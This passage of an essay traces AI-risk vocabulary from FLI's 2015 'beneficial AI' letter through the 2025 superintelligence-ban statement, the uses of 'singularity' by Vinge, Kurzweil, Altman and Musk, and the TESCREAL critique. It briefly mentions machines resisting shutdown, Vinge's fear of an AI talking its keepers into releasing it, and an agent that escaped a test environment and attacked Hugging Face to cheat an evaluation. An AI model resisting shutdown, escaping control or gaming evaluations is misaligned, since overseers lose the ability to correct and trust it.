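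The participants did not all agree. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended the view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. FLI asked the AI researchers there by what year human-level AI would be at least as likely as not. The median answer was 2055, but some guessed hundreds of years or more. They shared a sense of how outsiders saw the subject, though. Tegmark recalls that the audience laughed loudly when Russell mentioned the belief that only Luddites who know little about AI worry about AI.

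### The letter and the research document

The organisers and participants put what they could agree on into an open letter, which FLI released on 11 January and still has on its website as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily, that its potential benefits were huge, and that even an end to disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". They said researchers had so far concentrated on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". They recommended more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

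The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "intelligence explosion" or "existential", and its only word for anything that might go wrong is "pitfalls". It mentions the AAAI panel of 2008–09 in passing, but only a reader who knew what that panel had discussed could guess that anyone in Puerto Rico had talked about the end of humanity.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the research document attached to the letter, has the same title and goes into more detail. It begins with problems that were already visible, such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. It sorts the technical problems under four headings: verification (did the builders build the system correctly?), validity (did they build the right system?), security and control. It then applies the same headings to AI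 that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, which makes the distant problems look like harder versions of familiar ones.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" explains why "beneficial" is hard to pin down. A proof that a system is correct has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a system can still do harm if the world doesn't satisfy φ or if ψ is the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible will, if it can empty its own container, dump the same dirt and clean it up again for ever. A proof can't rule out a wrong ψ, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check it against.

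The long-term half of the document covers much of what MIRI had been working on. Russell and colleagues discuss machines that resist being switched off because they could not then finish their task, and machines that gather resources because resources help with almost any goal. Under "verification" they describe the Löbian obstacle, the problem of self-trust that MIRI had taken up by 2013. They cite at least six MIRI technical reports from 2014. They also cite Good's 1965 paper and Vinge's paper on the singularity, but only to support a remark about systems that might improve themselves "possibly many times in succession".

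The term "intelligence explosion" appears at the very end of the long-term half, in brackets and quotation marks. Russell and colleagues do not say how likely they think one is. They write that other projects have considered research on it potentially valuable, and quote the sceptical AAAI panel and Stanford's long-running study of AI, which asked whether people might lose control to superintelligent machines. Russell and colleagues also suggest researchers could "extend or critique" the approaches of groups such as MIRI.

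They argue for doing the work without making a forecast. The chance of AI surpassing people need only be non-negligible to justify a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house. They support this by pointing out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance argument justifies the modest sum they were asking for, but it would not have justified asking anyone to stop building AI.

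### Signatures and money

People who agreed on little else signed the letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than seventy AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories on the day of release. AAAI's *AI Magazine* later printed the text as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had signed. FLI eventually counted 11,251 signatures.

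The signatories that the Future of Life Institute lists as prominent include the president of AAAI, Tom Dietterich, and four members of the sceptical 2009 panel: Horvitz, Selman, Tom Mitchell and Oren Etzioni. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in deep learning, also signed, as did Stephen Hawking and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Bostrom and several of his FHI colleagues signed, along with Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and three other MIRI researchers. Ben Goertzel, who had rejected the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea" in 2010, signed alongside the people he had been arguing with. The list also includes someone from Singularity University.

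Despite the mild wording, the older story still appeared in the press. FLI had kept reporters out of the conference but welcomed coverage of the letter, and *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists thirteen outlets that reported on it, from the BBC to Popular Science. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* presented the letter as a response to fears of AI "developing beyond human control". Many of the organisers probably had that fear in mind, but the letter did not say so.

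Money followed within days. Musk had promised at the conference to pay for a research programme, and on 15 January CSER (2015) announced that he was giving $10 million, which FLI would administer. Most of it was for technical research on AI, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics. FLI made the letter's phrase a condition of funding. Its call for proposals in the first half of 2015 asked for research aimed at keeping AI "robust and beneficial", according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*.

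The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received almost 300 proposals. In July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that reviewers had recommended 37 teams, about one applicant in eight. Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project would give them about $7 million over three years, an average of about $190,000 per team. FLI reserved $4 million of Musk's money for later, so about $1 million of the first round must have come from Open Philanthropy.

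The film *Terminator Genisys* opened in the same week. In FLI's press release, Tegmark objected that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". He explains in *Life 3.0* that the films are wrong about how AI could become dangerous. He worries about very competent machines with the wrong goals, which could do harm without malice or robot bodies.

### What the founders gave as their reasons

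Tegmark and Russell gave several reasons for their choices, none of which concerns the word "singularity". Chita-Tegmark wanted a name that did not sound gloomy. Tegmark wanted a conference title that would not scare off AI researchers. He also wanted to change the field's goal, and he sums up the letter as a proposal to aim at "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", which is sharper than anything in the letter itself.

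Russell seems to have cared more about the definition than the tone. In the research document, he and his co-authors wrote that AI researchers have a duty to make sure their work has good effects, and they rejected the charge that their agenda was "anti-AI". In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that machines are usually considered intelligent if their actions can be expected to achieve their own objectives, and he called them beneficial if their actions can be expected to achieve ours. On this view, "beneficial" corrects the standard account of AI, so Russell would have had a reason to use the word even if nobody had been frightened by the subject.

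The evidence suggests that FLI was not trying to distance itself from Kurzweil, as Muehlhauser and Bostrom had been. FLI had put "singularity scenarios" on the programme for its launch and invited Vinge to Puerto Rico. In a list of definitions in *Life 3.0*, Tegmark gives "Singularity" as a synonym for "intelligence explosion". He quotes the sceptics' joke that it is "the rapture of the geeks", but he went on using the word.

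A better-supported inference is that FLI left the danger out of the letter so that more researchers would sign it. Tegmark gives this reason for the conference's title, and the same people wrote the title and the letter within a few weeks of each other. The insurance argument also supports this inference, because it is designed for readers who think the danger is remote. But the organisers may also have left the danger out because the participants disagreed about it, and a joint letter can contain only what all its signatories accept. Both explanations are probably true, and either would have produced the same text.

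### Asilomar

FLI named its next conference Beneficial AI 2017 and held it that January at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes a two-day workshop for grant recipients, followed by two and a half days of discussion with people from economics, law, ethics and philosophy. Attendees included Larry Page of Google, Musk, LeCun, Bengio and Yudkowsky, and Kurzweil appears in the group photograph. Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, also attended.

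The participants drew up 23 principles, and FLI kept only those that at least 90% supported. The first repeats Tegmark's summary of the 2015 letter almost word for word. Most of the others concern matters such as safety, privacy, transparency and the sharing of benefits. The last five, listed as longer-term issues, bring back nearly everything the letter had left out. One is that people should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Another is that people should strictly control systems that improve or copy themselves recursively, which is Good's idea turned into a safety rule. The final principle is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

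In two years, FLI had moved Good's runaway from a bracket in an attached document to a principle that prominent researchers endorsed. The principles do not commit anyone to believing that an intelligence explosion will happen. They set out what people should do if one becomes possible, and another of the five advises against strong assumptions about how capable AI might become. A sceptic could accept the rule about self-improvement, just as someone who doubts there is life on Mars can accept a rule about sterilising spacecraft.

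### A phrase that nobody opposes

The obvious objection to "beneficial AI" is that it excludes nothing, since nobody is in favour of harmful AI. Kurzweil could endorse the phrase as easily as Yudkowsky could, and in effect he did. His praise for Tegmark's book appears in the publicity for a Cambridge lecture, Talks.cam's *Life 3.0* (2017). Companies trying to build superintelligence could adopt the phrase too. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who had both been in Puerto Rico, helped found OpenAI in December 2015 with the declared aim of AI that would benefit humanity.

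FLI would reply that this was the point. Its first goal was to make safety research mainstream, and a phrase that divided researchers would have defeated that goal. The founders were asking for a field of study, and people can study a problem together while disagreeing about how bad it is. The reply also fits the founders' position as outsiders, who could invite AI researchers to help but could not tell them what to worry about. *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's critical review of *Life 3.0*, describes AI safety circles as made up of science popularisers and some wealthy industrialists, and warns against thinking that the movement arose among engineers in machine-learning laboratories. Tegmark, a cosmologist backed by a Skype founder's money, says much the same about his own conference.

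Tegmark also uses the phrase more narrowly than its critics might expect, for a position that many people reject. He sorts people by when they expect human-level AI to arrive and whether they think it will be good. Digital utopians, such as Page and Kurzweil, think it will come fairly soon and will almost certainly be good. Techno-sceptics, such as Ng and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, think it is too far off to worry about. Luddites are sure it will be bad and oppose AI. Members of the "beneficial-AI movement" think the outcome is open and that research now can improve it.

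Someone who reads "beneficial AI" without Tegmark's diagram will not learn that the outcome is in doubt. Signatures on the letter show only that thousands of people would like AI to go well and think research would help. The phrase helped FLI attract many signatories but made it hard to tell what they believed. FLI could accept this in 2015, when it wanted only their names and grant proposals.

### The statement of 2025

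By 2025 FLI wanted something that many AI developers would refuse. On 22 October it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in" (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). One signatory stressed in the Asia Times that this was not a temporary pause like the one FLI had asked for in 2023.

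Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the dangers that the 2015 letter had covered with the word "pitfalls", from unemployment and the loss of civil liberties to "the possibility of human extinction". In it Russell, who had put the intelligence explosion in quotation marks ten years earlier, said that the technology's own developers saw a significant chance of it causing extinction.

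The statement drew far more signatures than the letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000, and FLI's counter has since passed 134,000. FLI had built the letter around AI researchers, whereas the signatories named in the statement's press release include Prince Harry, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and an adviser to the Pope. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both. The press release does not name Musk, LeCun, the founders of DeepMind or the head of Nvidia, all prominent signatories of the 2015 letter.

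Plain speaking did not make FLI more careful. Hardin quotes Tegmark as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to come from FLI's own poll, in which only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The other 95% had not all rejected superintelligence, and 64% of all respondents wanted to hold off until scientists agreed it was safe.

The change of tone is best explained by the difference in what FLI was asking for. People can sign up for research without deciding whether superintelligence is dangerous, but there is no reason to ban it unless it is. "Beneficial AI" could not have named the target of a ban, because everyone a ban might target was already in favour of beneficial AI. Two other explanations are possible but explain less. The gentle approach may have failed, since ten years of talk about beneficial AI had not stopped companies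 from racing to build what FLI's founders feared. Or it may have worked and no longer been needed, because Hinton and Bengio could now warn of extinction in public.

This also makes it unlikely that the early language reflected a milder view of the danger. FLI's founders wanted to reduce existential risk from the start, as CSER told its readers in 2014, and anyone could read the research document attached to the letter. But the letter itself concealed how worried its organisers were, and a signatory who had read only its four paragraphs could reasonably feel surprised by what the organisers did next.

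The Future of Life Institute still uses positive names, such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration it published in March 2026. It introduces the declaration as a choice between AI that replaces people and AI that serves them. "Pro-human" is as positive as "beneficial", but it implies an opposing side.

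## Does the word imply that the future is inevitable and good?

When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, it assumed that people could still decide whether to build it. The word "singularity" can suggest otherwise. People who speak of "the" singularity, sometimes with a date attached, often sound as if it will come whatever anyone does, and many sound pleased about it. If the word does imply something inevitable and good, a group that warns about AI has a reason other than embarrassment to avoid it. But the two assumptions don't have to go together. Vernor Vinge came close to believing that the singularity was inevitable, but he never accepted that it would be good.

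### How Kurzweil gets a date

Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a calculation about hardware, which the futurist David Wood explains in *What is the Singularity?*, a book chapter published by Transpolitica. Kurzweil estimates the computing power of one human brain from its number of neurons, then compares it with the computing power that $1,000 buys, which has grown roughly exponentially since the 1960s. If the trend continues, a $1,000 computer will match all human brains combined by about 2045. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, which is a billion times $1,000, each year's new hardware will have a billion times the power of all human brains, the threshold Kurzweil uses.

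Nothing in this calculation depends on what anyone decides. A mistake in it could move the date by decades but would not cancel the event. Vinge described a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, where participants disagreed about the raw power of a brain. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than people assumed, which could leave the computers short by a factor of ten billion. The estimates differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings, which would take about 35 years if computing power doubled every eighteen months.

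Wood thinks the calculation is useful for getting the public's attention but poor for forecasting, for four reasons. Transistors are shrinking more slowly than they did. Software does not improve along a smooth curve. A single breakthrough, such as the success of deep learning around 2012, can bring a lot of progress at once. And technology only keeps advancing if society is stable and supports it. The last reason matters most here because it makes progress depend on human choices, including whether to keep supporting the work.

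Kurzweil's publishers present his forecasts as certain. Penguin, which published his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* in Britain, promises that AI "will exceed human levels of intelligence" by the end of the decade. It says that AI will become superintelligent in the 2030s, and that by 2045 people will be able to connect their brains to it and become a million times more intelligent. The book's website calls this an "eventuality" that is "drawing ever nearer". Some of this certainty may come from the publicists who write such copy, but Kurzweil still stood by his forecasts in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, published by ma.hu.

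### The argument with an "if" in it

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is conditional. Machines leave human intelligence far behind only if somebody builds one that designs machines better than people do, and only if its improvements compound. Good did not argue that anyone had to build the first machine, though he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would in the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but its failure doesn't weaken his argument. Kurzweil's claim is largely about timing, so it would be much weaker if 2045 passed without a singularity.

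In Good's argument, people still decide whether to build such a machine, how quickly, and with what goals. Vinge thought they had less choice. He accepted that the singularity might never happen. If brains were far more powerful than most people at the workshop believed, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would end up with very powerful computers that never "wake up". But he thought that if the singularity could happen, it would. Even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, the work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A law against it would only ensure that somebody else achieved it first.

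He also doubted that people could keep such a machine under control. A mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that also set it free. Strict rules built into the machine would make it less capable than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

Vinge thought that the singularity's arrival was inevitable but that its consequences were partly open. He called it an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible, then added, "And yet ... we are the initiators." He compared it to an avalanche, which something small can set off. He thought people could still choose some of the starting conditions, although he admitted that they might not know which nudge was the right one.

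An older use of the word is even further from fatalism, because it describes situations where small choices matter most. Wood quotes an 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell about "singular points", where an influence too small to notice can have enormous results. Maxwell's examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside and the spark that starts a forest fire. Someone standing on the ridge between two valleys can't predict which one they will end up in, because the slightest deviation decides it.

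For a group that asks people to change the future, it matters whether only the arrival of superintelligence is inevitable or its outcome is too. If it is certain to arrive but might turn out well or badly, research on how to make it safe becomes more urgent. The research programme that the Future of Life Institute launched in 2015 would make sense to someone who agreed with Vinge, but the ban it asked for ten years later would not, because Vinge thought bans only changed who built superintelligence first. If the outcome is also certain, there is nothing to do except wait. Belief in inevitability also weakens restraint, because a company that thinks its rivals will build superintelligence anyway can tell itself that stopping would hurt it badly and change nothing. Anyone who wants that company to hold back has to convince it either that superintelligence is not inevitable or that its rivals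 will stop too.

If "singularity" implies that the future is inevitable and good, that would be a good reason to give up the word, but no organisation seems to have given it. In 2012 and 2013 the Singularity Institute said it was worried about confusion, first with Kurzweil's curves and then with Singularity University. The Future of Life Institute's founders gave reasons for choosing hopeful language but none for avoiding "singularity". Bostrom came closest when he complained that the word had an "almost millenarian" aura, since millenarians expect a transformation already determined by God or history. But he did not say that these associations discouraged people from acting.

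The Singularity Institute's early use of the word was not fatalistic either. In 2006 it still described its mission on its website as hastening the singularity, which implies that people could affect when it happened.

### Vinge's fears and Kurzweil's hopes

In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge predicted that soon after people had the means to create superhuman intelligence, "the human era will be ended". He thought the time after that could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. The new world might still use minds of roughly human ability, built for narrow jobs such as processing signals. Some might be so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital, yet they might be the closest thing to humans left. Despite his "rampant technological optimism", Vinge wrote, he sometimes thought he would be more comfortable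 if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

He also described the best outcome he could imagine, in which people become their own successors and live as long as they like, but even that troubled him. A mind that never grew would seem, after a few thousand years, more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. A mind that kept growing might eventually have no fellow-feeling for the person it had once been. He had hoped that improving human minds would be safer than building artificial ones, but he ended up unsure, because improving them might create a "sinister elite" and a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than one that evolution had shaped for fighting. He concluded that the new era would be too different from ours to count as good or evil.

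Von Neumann had spoken only of a point beyond which human affairs "could not continue" as we know them. Kurzweil made the merger of people and machines the centre of the idea, and subtitled his 2005 book *When Humans Transcend Biology*. According to Kahn's Fortune feature *Welcome to the singularity* (2026), Kurzweil added to Vinge's idea the claim that people would escape the limits of their bodies and brains by joining with computers. Much of the optimism comes from this step. Vinge feared that superhuman minds would treat people as people treat animals, and that particular fear disappears if people themselves become the superhuman minds.

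Kurzweil still takes this view. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he describes AI as a way for people to grow and concludes, "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans." (Fortune notes that he advises a company working on brain-computer interfaces.) He expects people to merge with machines because it is in their nature to grow. Vinge thought people's competitive nature would lead them to create superhuman minds. In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes, the person who remains "may not even be you". Vinge had raised much the same problem in 1993.

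According to Wood, Singularity University has used "singularity" to mean little more than the disruption that follows when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. Its courses have had themes such as "Harness the power of exponential technology". Someone who learned the word there would think of it as a business opportunity, with some risk to firms slow to notice.

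Kurzweil and the university made the word hopeful, but it never completely lost its more threatening meaning. The science-fiction writer David Brin, whom Wood quotes, distinguished in 2004 between a "positive singularity" and a "negative singularity", in which technology races ahead and destroys what people value. The Singularity Institute also used an adjective in 2012, when it asked donors to support work "toward a positive Singularity". It would not have needed the adjective if the word had already meant something good. But an organisation whose main message is a warning has a problem if it must keep adding adjectives to make the danger clear.

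Bostrom is the only person in this account who clearly objected to the word's optimism, complaining in 2014 of its "techno-utopian connotations". The founders of the Future of Life Institute wanted a positive name for their organisation that same year, and the phrase they went on to promote, "beneficial AI", sounds more hopeful than "singularity". The word's optimism therefore does not explain why AI risk organisations as a group gave it up.

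### "We are in the singularity"

By 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies were using the word "singularity" freely. They usually meant something good by it, but they disagreed about when it would happen and how much people could still influence it.

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a short essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, which opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected systems that "figure out novel insights" to arrive in 2026, followed perhaps in 2027 by robots that do tasks in the real world. The first forecast came true. Kahn reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by an AI model in October 2026, covering more than 370 open problems. Altman told his readers that they would get used to such advances, because "wonders become routine, and then table stakes" (the least that anyone expects).

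Altman's essay uses all three of the ideas that Yudkowsky had tried to separate: an event horizon, "one smooth curve" of exponential progress, and AI that speeds up AI research, which Altman calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Vinge's horizon was a limit on what people could foresee, but Altman says we have already passed his and still makes dated predictions. He seems to mean a point of no return. This fits the physics, since nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can get out, but it turns Vinge's claim about foresight into a claim that the future is inevitable.

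Many readers took it that way. TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* reported that Altman had revealed that human-level AI "is now inevitable", although his essay, "The Gentle Singularity", does not use the word "inevitable". *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, pointed out that he was hardly a disinterested observer and that his title was meant to make the change sound manageable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* objected that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine".

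The criticism fits the essay's tone but not all of its contents. Altman also wrote that companies have to solve the alignment problem before they make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and that society must decide on "broad bounds" for its use. Both statements imply that people still have choices.

In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He expected it to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". A few days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

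Altman then moved the event back into the future. On a podcast released on 6 December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He still expected cures, nanobots and perhaps a space elevator, but he called for governments to cap how far AI may outstrip human intelligence, so that people can still "make good predictions about the future". He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, which he said was hard to accept for a "natural-born tech accelerationist". Vinge had described the singularity as an opaque wall across the future that nobody could avoid reaching. Altman was now asking governments to stop AI before that point, so his latest use of the word implies that the singularity is close and mostly hopeful, but not inevitable.

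Elon Musk's statements are harder to reconcile. In January 2026 he said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", according to LaPresse (2026). He was talking about an era of abundance, so the remark was both hopeful and fatalistic. He also declared 2026 "the year of the Singularity". Electrek (2026) noted that he had previously predicted human-level AI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. He later posted "Just the very early stages of the singularity" about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents talk to one another. Fortune (2026) took this to be ominous, but it could also be read as hopeful.

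Musk has also long warned that humanity might be only a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026), he suggested in October 2026 that this could count as success if superintelligence went on to spread beyond Earth. He kept his concerns about safety. This outcome would be good for intelligence but not obviously for people, which makes his statement the closest of the recent ones to the mixture of doom and hope in Vinge's paper.

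*The singularity is nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) is the clearest example of the word being used as a promise with a date attached. One chapter is called "Life is getting exponentially better", and Penguin's page for the book calls it "fundamentally optimistic". Kurzweil also addresses the dangers in the last two chapters, "Peril" and "Dialogue with Cassandra", the latter named after the prophet whose warnings nobody believed. The order of the chapters suggests that he sees the risks as something for people to manage on the way to an inevitable future.

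Other leaders used the word for what they could already observe. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told its investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. They admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", but reported that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year and that the typical new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's new customers had at the same stage. These figures strongly suggest a boom in new businesses, which is closer to Singularity University's meaning than to Vinge's. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, returned to Vinge's meaning when he told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. He meant that AI was accelerating science to a pace people would struggle to follow.

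Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", which implies a direction but no date. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, usually a critic of such talk, thought that "foothills" was "safer". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complained that none of these leaders had defined the word, and argued that the world met none of the usual definitions. If the singularity means growth beyond human control, for example, people could still switch the machines off, and he thought that greed was the main reason they didn't. The fatalistic use of the word does practical harm because a person who takes Musk's "point of no return" literally has no reason to consider switching anything off, and the harm is greater when the speaker runs an AI company.

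### Keeping the word as a warning

Wood shows that a writer can keep the term "the Singularity" without assuming that the future is inevitable or good. He defines it as an unprecedented break in human history that is set off by AI more intelligent than people in every way, lasts at most about a decade, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. His definition includes no date and no judgement about whether the result is good.

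He concludes from this that people have "no time to lose" in managing the technologies that could lead to superintelligence, because once superintelligence exists it will probably be too late. He wants developers to build concern for people deep into AI systems and to watch for warning signs that a system is about to become much more capable. He compares this to handling nuclear material, which people treat with care well before it reaches critical mass.

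Wood argues that people can have reason for alarm even when nobody can foresee the outcome. Wood's example is a terrorist who connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on random radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but the result will clearly be devastating. The example shows that an event can be alarming even if its timing is unpredictable, but it assumes that the result will be harmful, which is uncertain for AI. Wood's comparison of humans with gorillas and dolphins, whose fate depends on what people do, is a better argument for concern because it does not assume that AI will be hostile.

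Wood blames the word's bad reputation on its enthusiasts. He uses the term "Singularity Shadow" for the problems that come from an over-exuberant belief that the hard questions have easy answers, and he thinks these problems put the public off a subject that deserves serious attention. He responds by explaining the word again and setting aside the unhelpful definitions, as Yudkowsky did in 2007.

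When Transpolitica planned a new project for 2020, it moved the word "transhumanist" into the background because that word "tends to provoke many hostile reactions". Other groups dropped "singularity" for the same reason, so Wood presumably kept it because he thought the idea was worth the trouble of explaining.

### What the other words assume

None of the replacements is neutral. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The phrase avoids associations with the rapture and with merging with machines, but it keeps the smooth curve, the part of Kurzweil's idea that makes the future sound fixed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both tried to avoid the word "exponential" as well.

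"Intelligence explosion" implies that improvements compound fast enough to run away, which its critics disagreed about. Someone who expects gradual self-improvement would seem to concede the point by using the phrase. "Superintelligence" may suggest that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine can simply have more of. Marcus objects that intelligence has many dimensions and that progress has been quick on some and slow on others. The usual definition still works despite this objection, because it requires a machine to beat people in virtually every domain. But if machines pass people at different times in different fields, there may be no clear moment when superintelligence arrives, and the word encourages people to look for one.

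The term "beneficial AI" doesn't specify who benefits. A company and the workers it replaces could both want beneficial AI and mean opposite things by it. The artist and scholar Dejan Grba makes a similar criticism of Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), writing that Tegmark admits people's interests conflict but avoids discussing existing inequalities of power. Altman asked "aligned to whose values?" about alignment in a 2026 interview that Fortune quotes.

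Grba mainly criticises the idea of existential risk. He argues that Bostrom's definition puts a nuclear holocaust in the same category as a future without major technological progress, even one where people live sustainably and fairly. The criticism is sound, because Bostrom's own list of existential disasters includes the "crunch", which covers such a future. Grba is less convincing about *Superintelligence*. He says there is no reason to believe that software would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require this, because power is useful for almost any goal.

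The term has one advantage over "the singularity" for a group that wants people to act, because a risk may not happen and so the phrase leaves room for prevention. It still carries some optimism. Bostrom counts the loss of humanity's potential as a catastrophe because he thinks that potential is immense, and much of it depends on the technologies that Kurzweil looks forward to.

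## Was it only a change of words?

If "existential risk" still rests partly on hopes that Kurzweil shares, the groups that preferred the term may only have found better words for beliefs they already held, as some critics think. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) credited Kurzweil with popularising the idea of superintelligent machines and Bostrom with "legitimizing" it, treating it as one idea that passed from an inventor to an Oxford philosopher.

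Critics who say that only the words changed may mean that the beliefs stayed the same, which anyone can check by comparing what the organisations wrote before and after. They may also mean that the new words hid the old beliefs, which would be more discreditable but is harder to show.

### Seven movements under one acronym

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, made the fullest case for continuity in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They wanted to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, so the history of labels is only part of their argument. They traced the ambition to seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism; Extropianism, the libertarian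 branch of transhumanism that Bostrom joined in 1996; singularitarianism; cosmism, which hopes to spread through the universe and re-engineer it; rationalism, the community around LessWrong; effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible; and longtermism, which puts the far future above almost anything happening now.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) draws on the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on who funded what, and histories of eugenics. It concludes that the movements share ancestors and members, a belief that the future holds either utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and very rich supporters.

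In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres had already argued that the movements form "a single entity extended across time" from the late 1980s, each growing out of earlier ones and overlapping with them. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres pointed out that the word "longtermism" dates only from 2017. Torres had spent years among people who worked on existential risk, and regards them as longtermists who did not yet have the word. If Torres is right, adopting a new word is not evidence that a group's beliefs have changed.

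Globaia's digest of the paper lists the organisations connected with each movement. MIRI appears three times, under singularitarianism as the Singularity Institute and under rationalism and longtermism by its present name. FHI appears under transhumanism and longtermism, and CSER and FLI under longtermism alone. Only MIRI had an old label to drop, so only MIRI can literally be accused of relabelling. Critics of the other three would have to argue that they share the singularitarians' hopes.

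Torres has good evidence of shared hopes in some cases. Someone once asked Yudkowsky how many people might be allowed to die to prevent AGI, and he answered that there should be enough survivors to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres contrasts him with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks disaster very unlikely and wants AI built quickly. Torres thinks both men want a spacefaring civilisation of enhanced or digital people, despite their disagreement about the odds.

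This makes the charge harder to answer. The obvious defence is that Yudkowsky changed his mind, since he wanted superintelligence quickly in 2000 and feared it by 2003. Torres can reply that he changed his forecast but kept his idea of what would be worth having. That seems true of Yudkowsky, and of Bostrom too, who never hid his transhumanism. But the warning about AI doesn't depend on transhumanist hopes. Someone who wants humanity to stay on Earth and never alter itself has as much reason as Yudkowsky to worry about a machine that might kill everyone.

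The definition is also loose. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements as a "TESCREAList", which includes both Andreessen and Yudkowsky, although they want opposite things done about AI. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Gebru and Torres, questions whether such a label is informative. It defines singularitarianism as the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term, and by that definition MIRI was as singularitarian after 2013 as before. Torres defines it as the belief that the singularity will help to bring about a techno-utopia, which fits Kurzweil better than MIRI, which expected catastrophe unless somebody prevented it.

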